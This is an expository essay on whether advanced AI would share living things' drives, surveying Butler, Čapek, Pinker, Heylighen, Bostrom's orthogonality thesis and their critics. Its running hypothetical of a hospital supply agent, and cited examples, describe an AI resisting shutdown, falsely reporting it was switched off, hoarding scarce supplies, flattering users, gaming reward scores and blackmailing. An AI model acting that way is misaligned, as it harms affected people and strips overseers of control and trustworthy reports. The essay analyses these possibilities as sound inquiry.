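# Would advanced AI share the motives of living things, and is it bound by natural norms?

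## The question and the distinctions it needs

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what advanced systems would want, and many of their arguments start by comparing AI with living things. Animals, including humans, are products of natural selection, in which a population changes because heritable variants differ in how well they survive and are copied. People commonly attribute the urges to stay alive and to dominate rivals to that process. AI systems have a different origin. Some writers conclude that AI will therefore be harmless, and others that it will be more dangerous than any animal. Still others think the difference in origin matters little, because AI will develop similar motives in a different way. A further argument, about what AI ought to do, is that a machine is not part of nature, so natural norms (standards that supposedly follow from what a thing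 is by nature) do not apply to it.

Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI agent to keep its storerooms stocked. An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools such as email, a web browser and a purchasing account. This one does its job well. One Thursday, it reads in the mailbox it manages that the engineers will switch it off on Friday evening and start a replacement on Monday. What should we expect it to do?

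Someone might expect the agent to resist shutdown, because every capable creature they have met fights for its life. Someone else might expect it to comply, because its developers trained it to follow instructions. A third person might expect no reaction, because a shutdown is no loss to a thing with no stake in going on. The agent could also resist for a reason unrelated to love of life. If it cares about stock levels, it has grounds for staying on until Monday, because nobody will be placing orders over the weekend and some wards may run short.

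A *motive* is whatever in an agent reliably moves it toward some outcomes and away from others. It need not involve feeling or consciousness; a chess program has a motive to reach checkmate. An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps to reach something else. If the stock agent delays its shutdown to place the weekend's orders, staying on is an instrumental goal. If it would delay the shutdown even with every order placed and a competent replacement already running, staying on looks like a final goal. An observer who saw only the delay could not tell which kind of goal it was. Compliance is just as ambiguous, because an agent might accept shutdown either because it wants what its operators want or because it has worked out that resistance would fail.

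*Hostility* means aiming to harm others. An indifferent agent aims neither to harm others nor to protect them, but it can do a great deal of harm while pursuing another goal. Suppose that the stock agent, months before anyone thinks of replacing it, notices that saline is becoming scarce and buys everything the regional wholesalers have. Its own hospitals now have enough until spring, but a hospital outside the group runs out and postpones operations. The agent did not aim to harm the patients there, but its task gave their welfare no weight.

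"It will not hate us" does not imply "it will not harm us" unless hatred or something like it is the only likely source of serious harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, attacks that premise with the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose one final goal is to make paperclips. In a point-by-point reply to him, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes his summary that such a machine "doesn't hate you but you're made out of atoms that it can use". Caplan is sceptical about the danger but grants that AIs are not "automatically nice". Hatred does not imply harm either, since a hostile system with no means of acting would hurt nobody.

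*Anthropomorphism* is ascribing human traits to something without evidence that it has them, and *biomorphism* is the same error with the traits of living things. It is biomorphism to expect the stock agent to fight for its life simply because living things do. The prediction may still be true, because the agent may resist for other reasons. The error can also make people less worried, as when they count on the agent to be grateful to the engineers who built it.

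### Four arguments about motives

Most of what people expect from advanced AI, where they reason from its likeness or unlikeness to living things, fits one of four patterns.

| Claim about advanced AI | Usual ground for it | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| It will have the drives of living things | Any capable agent wants to survive and to come out on top | Danger |
| It will lack those drives | They come from evolution, which AI did not undergo | Safety |
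| It will lack the restraints of living things | Sympathy, shame and the need for others come from evolution too | Danger |
| It will take on human values | It learns from human writing and human approval | Safety |

Some argue that AI will be safe because it will lack animals' drives, and others that it will be dangerous because it will lack their restraints. Both arguments start from the premise that AI does not share the evolutionary history of animals. Anyone who is reassured that AI has no evolved lust for power has to ask what else it lacks. *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in The New Atlantis, argues that a machine without longings of its own could not comprehend human ones, because having longings is a precondition for sympathy, and that a being without longings very like ours "cannot be our friend". But a machine can be safe without being a friend,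 as a lift is. Neither conclusion follows from the shared premise alone. The argument for safety also requires that an agent without animal drives has no other source of harmful conduct. The argument for danger also requires that the agent has some goal that conflicts with human interests, and that nothing else, whether training or outside control, replaces the missing restraints.

If AI comes to resemble people, it matters which of their traits it shares, because a system trained on human writing learns from examples of cruelty as well as kindness.

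### How present systems are made

Most of this discussion concerns large language models and the agents that developers build on them. A large language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start with random values. In the first stage of training, developers run the model over a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next fragment more probable. After trillions of fragments, the model predicts text well. To do this, it has to learn much of what text depends on, including how people reason, bargain, plead and threaten. Nobody codes motives into it directly. At the end of this stage, it can continue a letter written out of kindness or one written as blackmail, depending on how the letter begins.

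The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer or a course of action and receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some scores come from people comparing answers, and developers commonly train another model to predict those preferences so that it can score far more answers than people could read. Other scores come from tasks with results that a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass tests. Because developers choose what to reward, the process partly resembles domestication, in which a foresighted breeder decides which variants to copy, though here the algorithm mostly alters one model instead of choosing among many. But the score depends on behaviour, so it cannot distinguish between two motives that lead to the same behaviour in training, and developers may find out which one the model has only when circumstances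 change. The stock agent, for example, might have come out of training with a motive to keep patients supplied or a motive to keep its stock figures high, and nobody could tell which from its behaviour under ordinary conditions.

### From Butler's machines to side effects

The comparison of machines with living things is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. The English writer Samuel Butler obtained a copy of *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived in New Zealand. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on mechanisation and evolution in the nineteenth century, he published an anonymous dialogue about the theory in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in late 1862. On 13 June 1863, the newspaper published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius.

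Butler follows machinery from the lever to the Great Eastern, a giant steamship, and treats it as a new kingdom of life after the vegetable and the animal. He proposes that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. He traces the watch back to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and notes that some machines still carry useless parts that show their ancestry. He concludes that people are creating their own successors, which will rule, will have "No evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice", and will never be tortured by ambition.

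Butler expects the machines to keep people comfortable under that rule because they will need people, not because they are calm. People depend on horses and dogs and, on the whole, treat them well. Machines will likewise depend on people for fuel, repairs and, above all, reproduction. Butler recognizes that this dependence will last only until machines develop reproductive organs of their own, and he observes that machinery already helps to make machinery. The letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against every machine. Some of it is surely tongue in cheek (he claims that meat-eating has made farm animals happier), but it separates whether the machines bear malice from whether people stay in charge, two questions that later writers often confuse.

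Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923) brought the word "robot" into literature. Its robots are made of an artificial living substance, not metal, and the engineer who designed them left out whatever a worker can do without. Sulla, a robot typist, would let the staff cut her open. Asked what would happen to her then, she answers, "I should cease to move." The robots feel so little pain that they smash their own fingers in the machinery. Dr Gall, who runs the factory's experiments, is developing pain nerves to give them a motive to avoid injury, because the damage costs the owners money.

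Ten years later the robots are exterminating mankind, and the last people in the factory argue over the cause. Gall blames himself because he secretly changed a few hundred robots, chiefly their "irritability", to make them more human. Helena, the manager's wife, had asked him to do it, hoping that robots more like people would be unable to hate them. "Nobody can hate man more than man," her husband replies. Radius, one of the altered robots, has already told her that he wants to be "master over people", and his heart fluttered like a human one when Gall threatened him with the stamping mill. He has both a wish to dominate and a fear of death. Busman, the business manager, thinks Gall's changes don't matter, since there is only one altered robot for every million of the old kind. He blames the number of robots, because the factory filled every order until they were stronger than the people.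 Radius, whom Helena had put in the library so that he could read everything, gives his own account in the epilogue. "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings," he says, and tells the last man alive to read history.

Čapek's play is not evidence about machines, but it separates three causes that are easy to confuse: traits the makers put in, the robots' numbers, and the example of human conduct. It also undermines the comfort Butler took in machines' dependence on people. Dependence protects the weaker party only if the stronger one knows about it and acts on that knowledge. Čapek's robots depend on people to reproduce, as Butler's machines do, but they kill the people anyway and only then discover that nobody left alive knows how to make a robot.

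Later fiction kept the revolt and, very often, the hatred. One exception is the novel *Colossus* (1966), in which a defence computer takes over the world to carry out its assignment of preventing war. Researchers came to worry mainly about side effects. Yudkowsky, whom The New Atlantis quotes, calls the idea of robotic rebellion "silly", because resentment of low status and the urge to overthrow a chief come from the tribal politics of human ancestors. The essay takes him to mean that rational machines would have no interest in wiping people out. That reading is hard to reconcile with the paperclip maximizer, which uses people up even though it has no interest in them.

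The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the worry in general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, and that agents with very different final goals would still have reasons to pursue similar intermediate ones. Neither claim assumes that the AI hates anyone. If both are right, the hospital agent that stays on past Friday evening to place its orders is a closer model of the danger than Radius.

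## The argument that hostile motives come from evolution, which AI did not undergo

Radius, the altered robot in Čapek's play, fears the stamping mill and wants to be master over people. Several prominent scientists think that no real machine would come to want either thing by itself. They trace both motives to natural selection, which AI did not go through. In full, the argument runs like this:

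1. Animals seek survival and dominance because natural selection favoured ancestors that sought them.
2. AI systems have not gone through selection of that kind.
3. The drives have no other likely source, apart from a developer who deliberately builds them in.
4. So advanced AI will lack the drives unless somebody builds them in.

People who make the argument tend to leave the claim about other sources unstated, and most of the trouble lies there.

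### Horns, elephants and jets

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argue that intelligence is an adaptation that helps an animal get what it is after but "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". They think people confuse the two, and so accept science fiction plots in which HAL turns on its crew to save itself (*2001: A Space Odyssey*) or Skynet starts a nuclear war (*The Terminator*). They find the confusion understandable, since intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and leave offspring. Natural selection gave even the simplest organisms the goal of survival, but it did not shape AI, so they argue that a machine's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

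Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males live in looser groups and often fight, because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females do not seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over access to them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

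Male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence cannot be what makes only the males fight for dominance. But a female that never contests anyone's rank still flees from danger and walks a long way to water, so the animal examples do not separate intelligence from self-preservation. The article supports its claim about self-preservation only with its account of evolution.

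The explanation of why males fight is also awkward for the argument. Bulls fight because winners mate, so selection favoured fighting, although a bull need not know why he fights. A machine that can plan could work out for itself which behaviour would serve whatever goal it happens to have.

The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same case a year earlier in *We're told to fear robots* (2018), which Popular Science adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals because evolution, a competitive process, produced both. A designed system, he says, could just as easily think like the shmoos in Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner*, who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. In Pinker's account,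 those who fear AI infer from history that a machine smarter than people will treat them as people have treated other animals, which they domesticated or exterminated, and as technologically advanced societies have treated less advanced ones, which they enslaved or annihilated. He compares this to worrying that jets will carry off our cattle because they fly better than eagles.

The shmoo shows that a clever and entirely self-sacrificing mind is conceivable. But "just as easily" is a claim about likelihood, and Pinker offers nothing to support it. The jets in his analogy also sometimes kill eagles by colliding with them, so machines can do harm without hostile motives.

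That is roughly the worry about side effects, which Pinker discusses separately and also rejects. Suppose someone gives an AI the goal of maintaining the water level behind a dam, and it floods a town. Pinker considers such scenarios self-refuting because they assume that engineers are brilliant enough to build the machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and that the machine can do almost anything except work out what its operators meant. He considers interpreting a speaker's intentions part of intelligence.

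Pinker's point about testing is fair, but it rests on good engineering, not on evolution. His point about intentions is hard to reconcile with his own distinction between intelligence and motives. A system may understand that its operators want the town to stay dry, but to act on that belief it also needs a motive to do what they want, and Pinker has just argued that intelligence does not supply motives. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), replies that a sufficiently capable AI would know exactly what people meant, and the worry is that it would not care.

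### Heylighen's argument from self-production

Zador, LeCun and Pinker describe where the drives came from. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) tries to explain why anything has values at all, and therefore why a language model should have none of its own. By values he means systematic preferences, which are close to motives.

Heylighen begins with things that have no motives, such as a river, which does nothing to refill itself when it runs dry. A thirsty animal, by contrast, looks for water, and a plant sends its roots deeper. Heylighen attributes the difference to *autopoiesis*, a living system's continual production of its own parts. A cell makes the proteins and membranes it consists of, and it dies if production stops. To keep going, it has to take in energy and materials and get rid of waste. Shortage or injury can easily interrupt this process, a fragility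 called *precariousness*. This fragility gives an organism its first distinction between good and bad: whatever helps the process continue is good for it, and whatever threatens the process is bad.

Evolution has given organisms internal tests that let them act on that distinction before they are harmed. An animal that had to be poisoned to learn which berries are poisonous would die before it could use the knowledge. Heylighen calls these tests *vicarious selectors*, a term from Donald T. Campbell, who founded the evolutionary study of knowledge. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry, and a bacterium changes direction when it senses that food is getting scarcer. Selectors that evolved later let organisms respond to things at a greater distance, so you can see a thorn bush and walk round it as well as pull back from a thorn. Each selector is a proxy for fitness, meaning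 success at surviving, growing and reproducing. A proxy can mislead (some sweet fruit is poisonous), but selection weeds out organisms that make such mistakes systematically.

Humans, and probably other mammals, can also imagine several futures and choose one as a goal. Heylighen calls this *autotely*, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". A language model is *allotelic*, because its goals come from a user, and any goals it forms along the way are subordinate to the user's. It does not produce its own parts, and it does not consider threats to its continued running when it makes decisions. Technologies also spread by being useful, which is a different test from the one organisms face. Heylighen therefore expects AI to err towards flattery. He takes this seriously and cites cases, some ending in suicide, in which chatbots encouraged people's delusions. But he sees nothing in how these systems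 are made that would produce a desire for power.

This is a plausible account of why organisms care about carrying on. But it rules out such motives in machines only if precariousness is their only source, and Heylighen's description of training suggests another. He treats reinforcement learning as a kind of vicarious selection. The score stands in for usefulness much as taste stands in for nutrition, but the score can diverge from usefulness. Developers wanted helpful answers, but the people who compared answers often preferred agreeable ones, and the models became too agreeable. Training produced this tendency, although no chatbot's ancestors needed to flatter anyone to survive and no engineer set out to build a flatterer. Flattery is far from domination, but it shows that motives can have sources other than evolution and deliberate design.

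Heylighen would call the inclination an "acquired preference" rather than an "inherent value", because it lacks the persistence that bodily needs give to an animal's values. The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a similar distinction in *What Does AI Want?* (2026). He thinks the word "goal" misleads people because it covers both the drives of evolved creatures, which hold in every context and belong to a self that wants to preserve itself, and the narrow targets of programs, which have no self behind them. A moth benefits from deceptive markings because they help spread its genes. A language model in use has no such stake in whether it deceives anyone, so it produces only the appearance of deception.

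Suppose Boudry is right, and the hospitals' stock agent falsely tells the engineers that Friday's shutdown has gone through. The message benefits no genes, but the engineers still go home and leave the machine running. Boudry accepts that the appearance of a motive can be worrying enough, and anyone trying to predict the agent's conduct needs to know how persistent the behaviour is, whatever it is called.

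Boudry also writes that these systems will sit there until the end of time if nobody asks them anything. That describes a chatbot, but an agent is a model inside a loop that keeps giving it the next input. One of his readers objected that agents now pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and that this period is getting longer. The reader mentioned a break-in at the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which agents running on OpenAI's models carried out during a test. The incident is evidence that agents can keep up harmful activity that nobody requested, but it does not by itself show that they wanted to survive or to rule.

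### Whether needing electricity gives a machine a stake

Heylighen anticipates the objection that AI, like living things, needs energy. A data centre draws electricity and gives off heat, much as an organism eats and excretes. But if the power failed or the processors overheated, he says, the AI would just stop, without trying to restore the supply. The data centre's staff and equipment manage the energy, and the AI's decisions take no account of it. This seems right for a chatbot, since a system can depend on electricity without having any motive to keep the current on, as a desk lamp does.

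A robot vacuum cleaner is harder to place. When its battery runs low, it goes back to its dock. The makers gave it that behaviour because customers do not want to find it dead under the sofa. So a machine can look after its own energy supply without any evolutionary history, and the pressure to be useful, which Heylighen expects to keep AI submissive, can be what puts the behaviour there. (Nobody is afraid of the vacuum cleaner, of course. Self-maintenance is a long way from wanting power over people.)

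Now suppose the hospitals give the stock agent a budget for its own computing. It rents servers, renews the contract before it lapses, and moves its work elsewhere when a data centre goes offline. Its supply of power and hardware now affects its decisions. The agent is still not autopoietic, because it buys its parts rather than making them, and its goals still come from the hospitals. Heylighen's contrast between self-set and externally set goals therefore still holds, but it is much less reassuring, because an agent can guard its servers as stubbornly to keep a hospital supplied with saline as it would to preserve itself.

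Heylighen gives an example of an AI behaving badly in pursuit of a user's goal. The user is about to lose their job and asks the AI for help, and the AI looks for incriminating evidence with which to blackmail the boss. Heylighen thinks developers can prevent obvious wrongs like this by training models to refuse them. He is generally optimistic, but he warns that if AI agents came under selection for growing and copying themselves regardless of how useful they are to people, they could evolve values that conflict with ours and might compete with us for electrical power.

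### What follows from a different origin

Natural selection is the standard explanation of why animals try to stay alive, but its link to dominance is weaker. Heylighen writes as if selection led fairly directly to selfishness and pecking orders, yet the female elephants also evolved by natural selection and have no clear hierarchy. This is compatible with the argument, which requires only that selection explains dominance-seeking in the animals that do it.

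The claim that AI has not undergone comparable selection is right about the selection criterion, since developers keep the models that people find useful rather than those that leave the most descendants. That may change. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that competition could make selfish systems the most influential.

The claim that the drives have no other source is much weaker, as Pinker's example of eagles and jets illustrates. Eagles can fly because selection favoured ancestors that flew, but jets can fly without having evolved, because engineers built them to. The fact that AI did not evolve therefore cannot by itself show that it will not seek dominance, since the same reasoning would show that jets cannot fly.

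On the other hand, jets do not build nests or sit on eggs. A jet shares the traits of an eagle that help it do what jets are for. So it matters whether the drives in the argument are more like flying or more like nesting. I think the evidence points to some of each. Delight in rank, resentment of superiors and rage at a rival look like nesting.

These motives would not help a program that orders saline, so anyone who predicts them has to explain how the program would acquire them. Imitating human writing, which is full of them, is one possible way. Staying in operation and holding on to resources look more like flying, which is useful even to a machine that did not evolve. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to LeCun, a system that is off cannot finish any task. Whether control over people is similarly useful is disputed. Heylighen's account of how living things get their values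 does not rule out a machine acquiring motives because they are useful, but he argues separately that no possible computer could work through an aim as open-ended as removing every obstacle.

### Without our aggression, perhaps without our care

In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), Yudkowsky (2006) objects to anthropomorphism, as the reassuring side does, but is not reassured. He points out that our ancestors could predict every powerful mind they met by imagining themselves in its place, because all those minds were human and members of a species share their complex traits. If a trait needs ten genes, and each gene independently occurs in half the population, only one individual in 1,024 has the full set. Selection can therefore build complex machinery only from parts that nearly everyone already has. People share so much of this machinery that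 they forget it is there.

People humanize other minds even when they know better. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places at once. But when they retold stories about God, they put him in one place, doing one thing at a time. Another group got the same stories with Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering the whole earth, in God's place. They humanized the computer too, though less than the first group humanized God.

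Yudkowsky asks his readers to picture a map of all possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny circle, all living things a slightly larger one, and an AI could be anywhere on the rest of the map. Two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. We therefore can't assume that an AI would lack only the unwelcome human traits. Sympathy and a sense of fairness depend on particular machinery just as revenge does, so a mind without our aggression may also lack our care. Yudkowsky also warns against inventing reasons why an arbitrary optimizing process would be friendly, and gives natural selection as an example. Many biologists before the 1960s expected it to produce nice results and thought up elaborate reasons why it would. They were wrong, even though natural selection has no hostile motives.

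*If Anyone Builds It* rejects the alarming prediction that AIs will turn on people out of resentment at unpaid work, because a machine can be highly intelligent without the circuitry behind vengefulness or fairness. It expects AIs to be indifferent to people instead.

The map is limited as a guide to what developers will build, because they do not pick minds from it at random. They train models on human writing, which may bring some of our traits along. The claim that care can come only from evolution has the same gap as the claim about aggression. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy did not have to evolve for its social benefits and could arise naturally from the way a brain learns what is rewarding. *Against empathy-by-default* replies that brains can easily attach different feelings to similar situations, just as someone can feel differently about tofu and feta. If the reply is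 right, a machine could treat its own setbacks and a patient's pain differently, even if they were alike in some respects.

Yudkowsky uses the term "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for inferring what an AI will do from what it could do. In his example, someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes, without asking whether it would want to bake any. He finds the same gap in arguing from capability alone that a powerful AI would wipe out humanity, or that it would save millions of lives. He agrees with Zador, LeCun and Pinker that intelligence alone is no evidence of a wish to dominate. If the hospitals learn that their new stock agent outperforms people on every test, they know how effectively it could pursue a goal, but not which goal it would pursue.

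## Whether intelligence settles what an agent wants

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, a machine of almost any ability could have almost any final goal. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that either can change without the other. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which does not include wisdom or decency. A brilliant machine could therefore, without contradiction, want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

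The idea owes something to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Learning that the milk is off will lead you to pour it away only if you do not want to drink sour milk. If Hume was right, an agent could learn everything there is to know and still want what it wanted before. Bostrom uses Hume's view as support, but his argument does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or it might be highly intelligent without forming those beliefs. Engineers might also build a system so alien that it contains nothing we would call a belief or a desire.

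Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in any richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner and Bostrom is interested in what capable systems would do, whether or not they count as rational.

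### Possible, easy to build, or likely

The thesis is only that a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond ours in nearly every field) could have a bizarre goal. It does not imply that such a machine would be as easy to build as any other, or that somebody will probably build one. Bostrom notes that it also does not imply that people could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they like. He thinks a machine that calculates digits of pi for ever would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

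That last claim needs its own evidence, and it looks less obvious now than in 2012. Language models learn many human judgements from text without anyone coding them in, although a system can talk as if it had human values without having them.

If the thesis is true, a superintelligence devoted to human welfare is as possible as one devoted to paperclips, so the thesis alone does not show that a superintelligence would be hostile. Anyone who predicts harm also has to say how developers will build the system, which goals their methods tend to produce, and whether the system would have the means to hurt anyone. But if the thesis is true, we also cannot conclude that a machine will be kind just because it is intelligent.

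### The case for the thesis

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and no agent could use a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down. He sets such cases aside and argues that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other final goal.

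Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI receives a reward signal and works out which actions will produce the most reward. Its method is the same whatever the reward is for, so changing the signal changes the goal but not the intelligence. No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines asking such an agent to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who thinks that no clever machine could have a certain goal has to say that this designer would fail, and that a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong incentive would also fail to build the machine. Since a society can count as an intelligent system, they also have to say that a rich and determined society could not achieve the goal by its own efforts. That is hard to believe, because people have organised themselves with great skill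 around all sorts of aims, including terrible ones.

Armstrong thinks an AI about as intelligent as a person could have any goal a person can have, and human motives range from those of saints to those of serial killers. Threats widen that range further. If someone held a gun to your head, you might put all your ability into sorting buttons, and the gun would not make you any less intelligent. A single program could combine both roles, with one component checking progress on the buttons and punishing failure, and a more capable component working to avoid the punishment.

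Armstrong's argument about superhuman machines relies on an *oracle*, an AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. If the stock agent, which is not especially intelligent, could consult an oracle, it could ask which orders would keep the most wards supplied and then place them. A speculator's agent could ask the same oracle how to corner the regional market in saline. Each agent, together with the oracle, would form a superintelligent system with its own goal. Someone who believes that every superintelligence would become moral might reply that the oracle would refuse to help the speculator, so nobody could build an obedient one. But every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of actions, and Armstrong finds it strange that this general skill should be available only in the service of certain goals.

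He does not claim to have proved that people could build all these machines. For the machines people could build, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. His arguments make that claim plausible, but they do not show how often any particular goal would occur.

### Why a small target does not make a miss probable

A common argument for expecting disaster is based on counting the goals an agent could have. Very few of them, on this argument, are compatible with human survival, because most give people no weight and people are made of usable material. The conclusion is that an AI that somebody builds will probably have an incompatible goal.

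The premise may be right, though it is unclear how to count goals when there are infinitely many and their proportions depend on how we group them. The larger problem is that the conclusion treats building an AI as picking its goals at random. Nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, but we don't expect a novel to be gibberish, because novelists don't pick letters at random. Armstrong himself expects designers' methods to "focus on a narrow target in the space of goals", and he sees the thesis mainly as a warning to them that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom likewise thinks we could predict something about a machine's goals if we knew what its designers wanted and how competent they were. If engineers copied a human brain into software, we could expect the copy to keep some of that person's motives. Training an AI on human writing ties its motives to ours much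 more loosely, but it doesn't pick them at random either.

Developers can fail to give a system the goals they intend, because they train it using a score, and the score can be wrong. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, describes video-game systems that learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended. Such failures may be as mild as a chatbot flattering its users or much worse, depending on the training method and on how much power the system has. Counting the goals a system could possibly have doesn't show how serious a failure to expect.

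### Whether a clever agent would rethink its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the usual argument for catastrophe depends on using "intelligence" in two senses. As they reconstruct it, the argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and that superintelligent AI could therefore wipe us out. They accept the first premise if it concerns *general intelligence*, which is like ours but greater, and the second if it concerns *instrumental intelligence*, the skill of achieving a given goal. But if the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion does not follow.

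Müller and Cannon think a general intelligence can step outside the task in hand. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A chess program cannot do this because it has no information about anything beyond the board, and for the same reason it is no threat to humanity. For an example of a dangerous program, they imagine a vastly improved Go program that realises it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. They ask why a machine capable of these thoughts should never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

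The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider that thought but would judge it false. Greater intelligence makes some ideas harder to accept, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program's only measure of importance is the number of games won, nothing is more important than winning. He makes the same point about a paperclip maximizer that considers preserving ecosystems instead. It must compare the two goals by some standard, and its standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching is nearly always a mistake.

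Häggström describes an exception. A stronger AI captures the maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximizer agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximizer changes its final goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

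This is a good answer to the charge that the argument uses two senses of intelligence, because it shows how an agent could examine its whole situation, including its goal, in order to serve that goal. It does not show that real machines will have such fixed goals. People do change what they live for. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximizer could not do the same, Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal would never have been a paperclip maximizer. He admits that this is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

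Dung suggests that our true final goals may be basic drives such as hunger, which we do not revise either. Dung also suggests that machines may differ from people because the goals of many current AI systems come from a process separate from their reasoning, which may not be true of ours. The suggestion about hunger is doubtful, because a hunger striker puts something else first even though she cannot decide to stop being hungry. It is also unclear whether a language model trained on the writing of millions of people has a single final goal. If it has several conflicting motives, thinking about them could change which one it acts on, for better or worse.

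Reflecting agents might also settle on one of a limited number of goals, a possibility Häggström considers at Armstrong's suggestion. This falls between a world where almost any goal can last and one where every clever agent ends up with the same goal. Designers would then have to find out which of the limited set were good for people and start the machine close enough to one of the good ones.

### Whether learning would bring ethics with it

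The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that reflection might make a machine more ethical. He begins by noting that even the goal of maximizing paperclips is hard to specify. Programmers would have to decide whether staples count, whether a clip counts if it is too small to hold paper, and whether it counts if nobody can ever use it because the machine has turned all the paper and people into paperclips. They could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

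It is not obvious how a machine could learn a final goal. If it corrects the goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen proposes coherence as a standard too formal to be a goal itself. The machine would adjust its half-specified goals and its beliefs until they fitted together, and could revise any of them. People seem to do something similar when they work out what they really want, as Scrooge does when he comes to value good company over money.

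Petersen then extends coherence over time, using a character the philosopher Sharon Street based on Parfit's man. Hortense, who is also indifferent to future Tuesdays, books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. Someone in such conflict with herself is hardly a coherent agent, and Petersen concludes that coherence requires an agent to cooperate with its future selves. It is unclear who a program's future selves are, because it can split into copies or turn into something quite different. A machine that wants its successors to share its goals should therefore notice that it is itself a successor of its designers, who got many of their own goals from other people. Petersen thinks it would end up looking for coherence among everybody's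 goals, and that this may simply be what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, and he accepts that his argument fails for machines with goals simple enough to program exactly. The argument is weakest in its step from successors to predecessors. A woman may know that her parents had her so that somebody would take over the farm, and still become a dentist. Their plans help explain why she exists, but she can ignore them without being incoherent. A machine might treat its designers' intentions as the authority on what its goal means if they had trained it to, but coherence alone does not require that. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

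The philosopher Peter Railton reaches a similar hope through the study of learning. In an abstract in Utrecht University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), he notes that foraging animals use general-purpose learning to model their surroundings, and that these models include expectations about what is good or bad as well as about what will happen. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect and respond appropriately to the ethically relevant features of a situation. In a passage that Dung quotes, he suggests that this capacity may share a root with the capacity to respond to evidence, citing cognitive deficits in psychopaths as part of his evidence. If so, a machine with high general intelligence might well have both capacities, and removing its ethical sensitivity could seriously damage its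 other abilities. Railton does not say that an amoral superintelligence is impossible, so the orthogonality thesis could be true even if he is right. But the outcome people fear would be much less likely.

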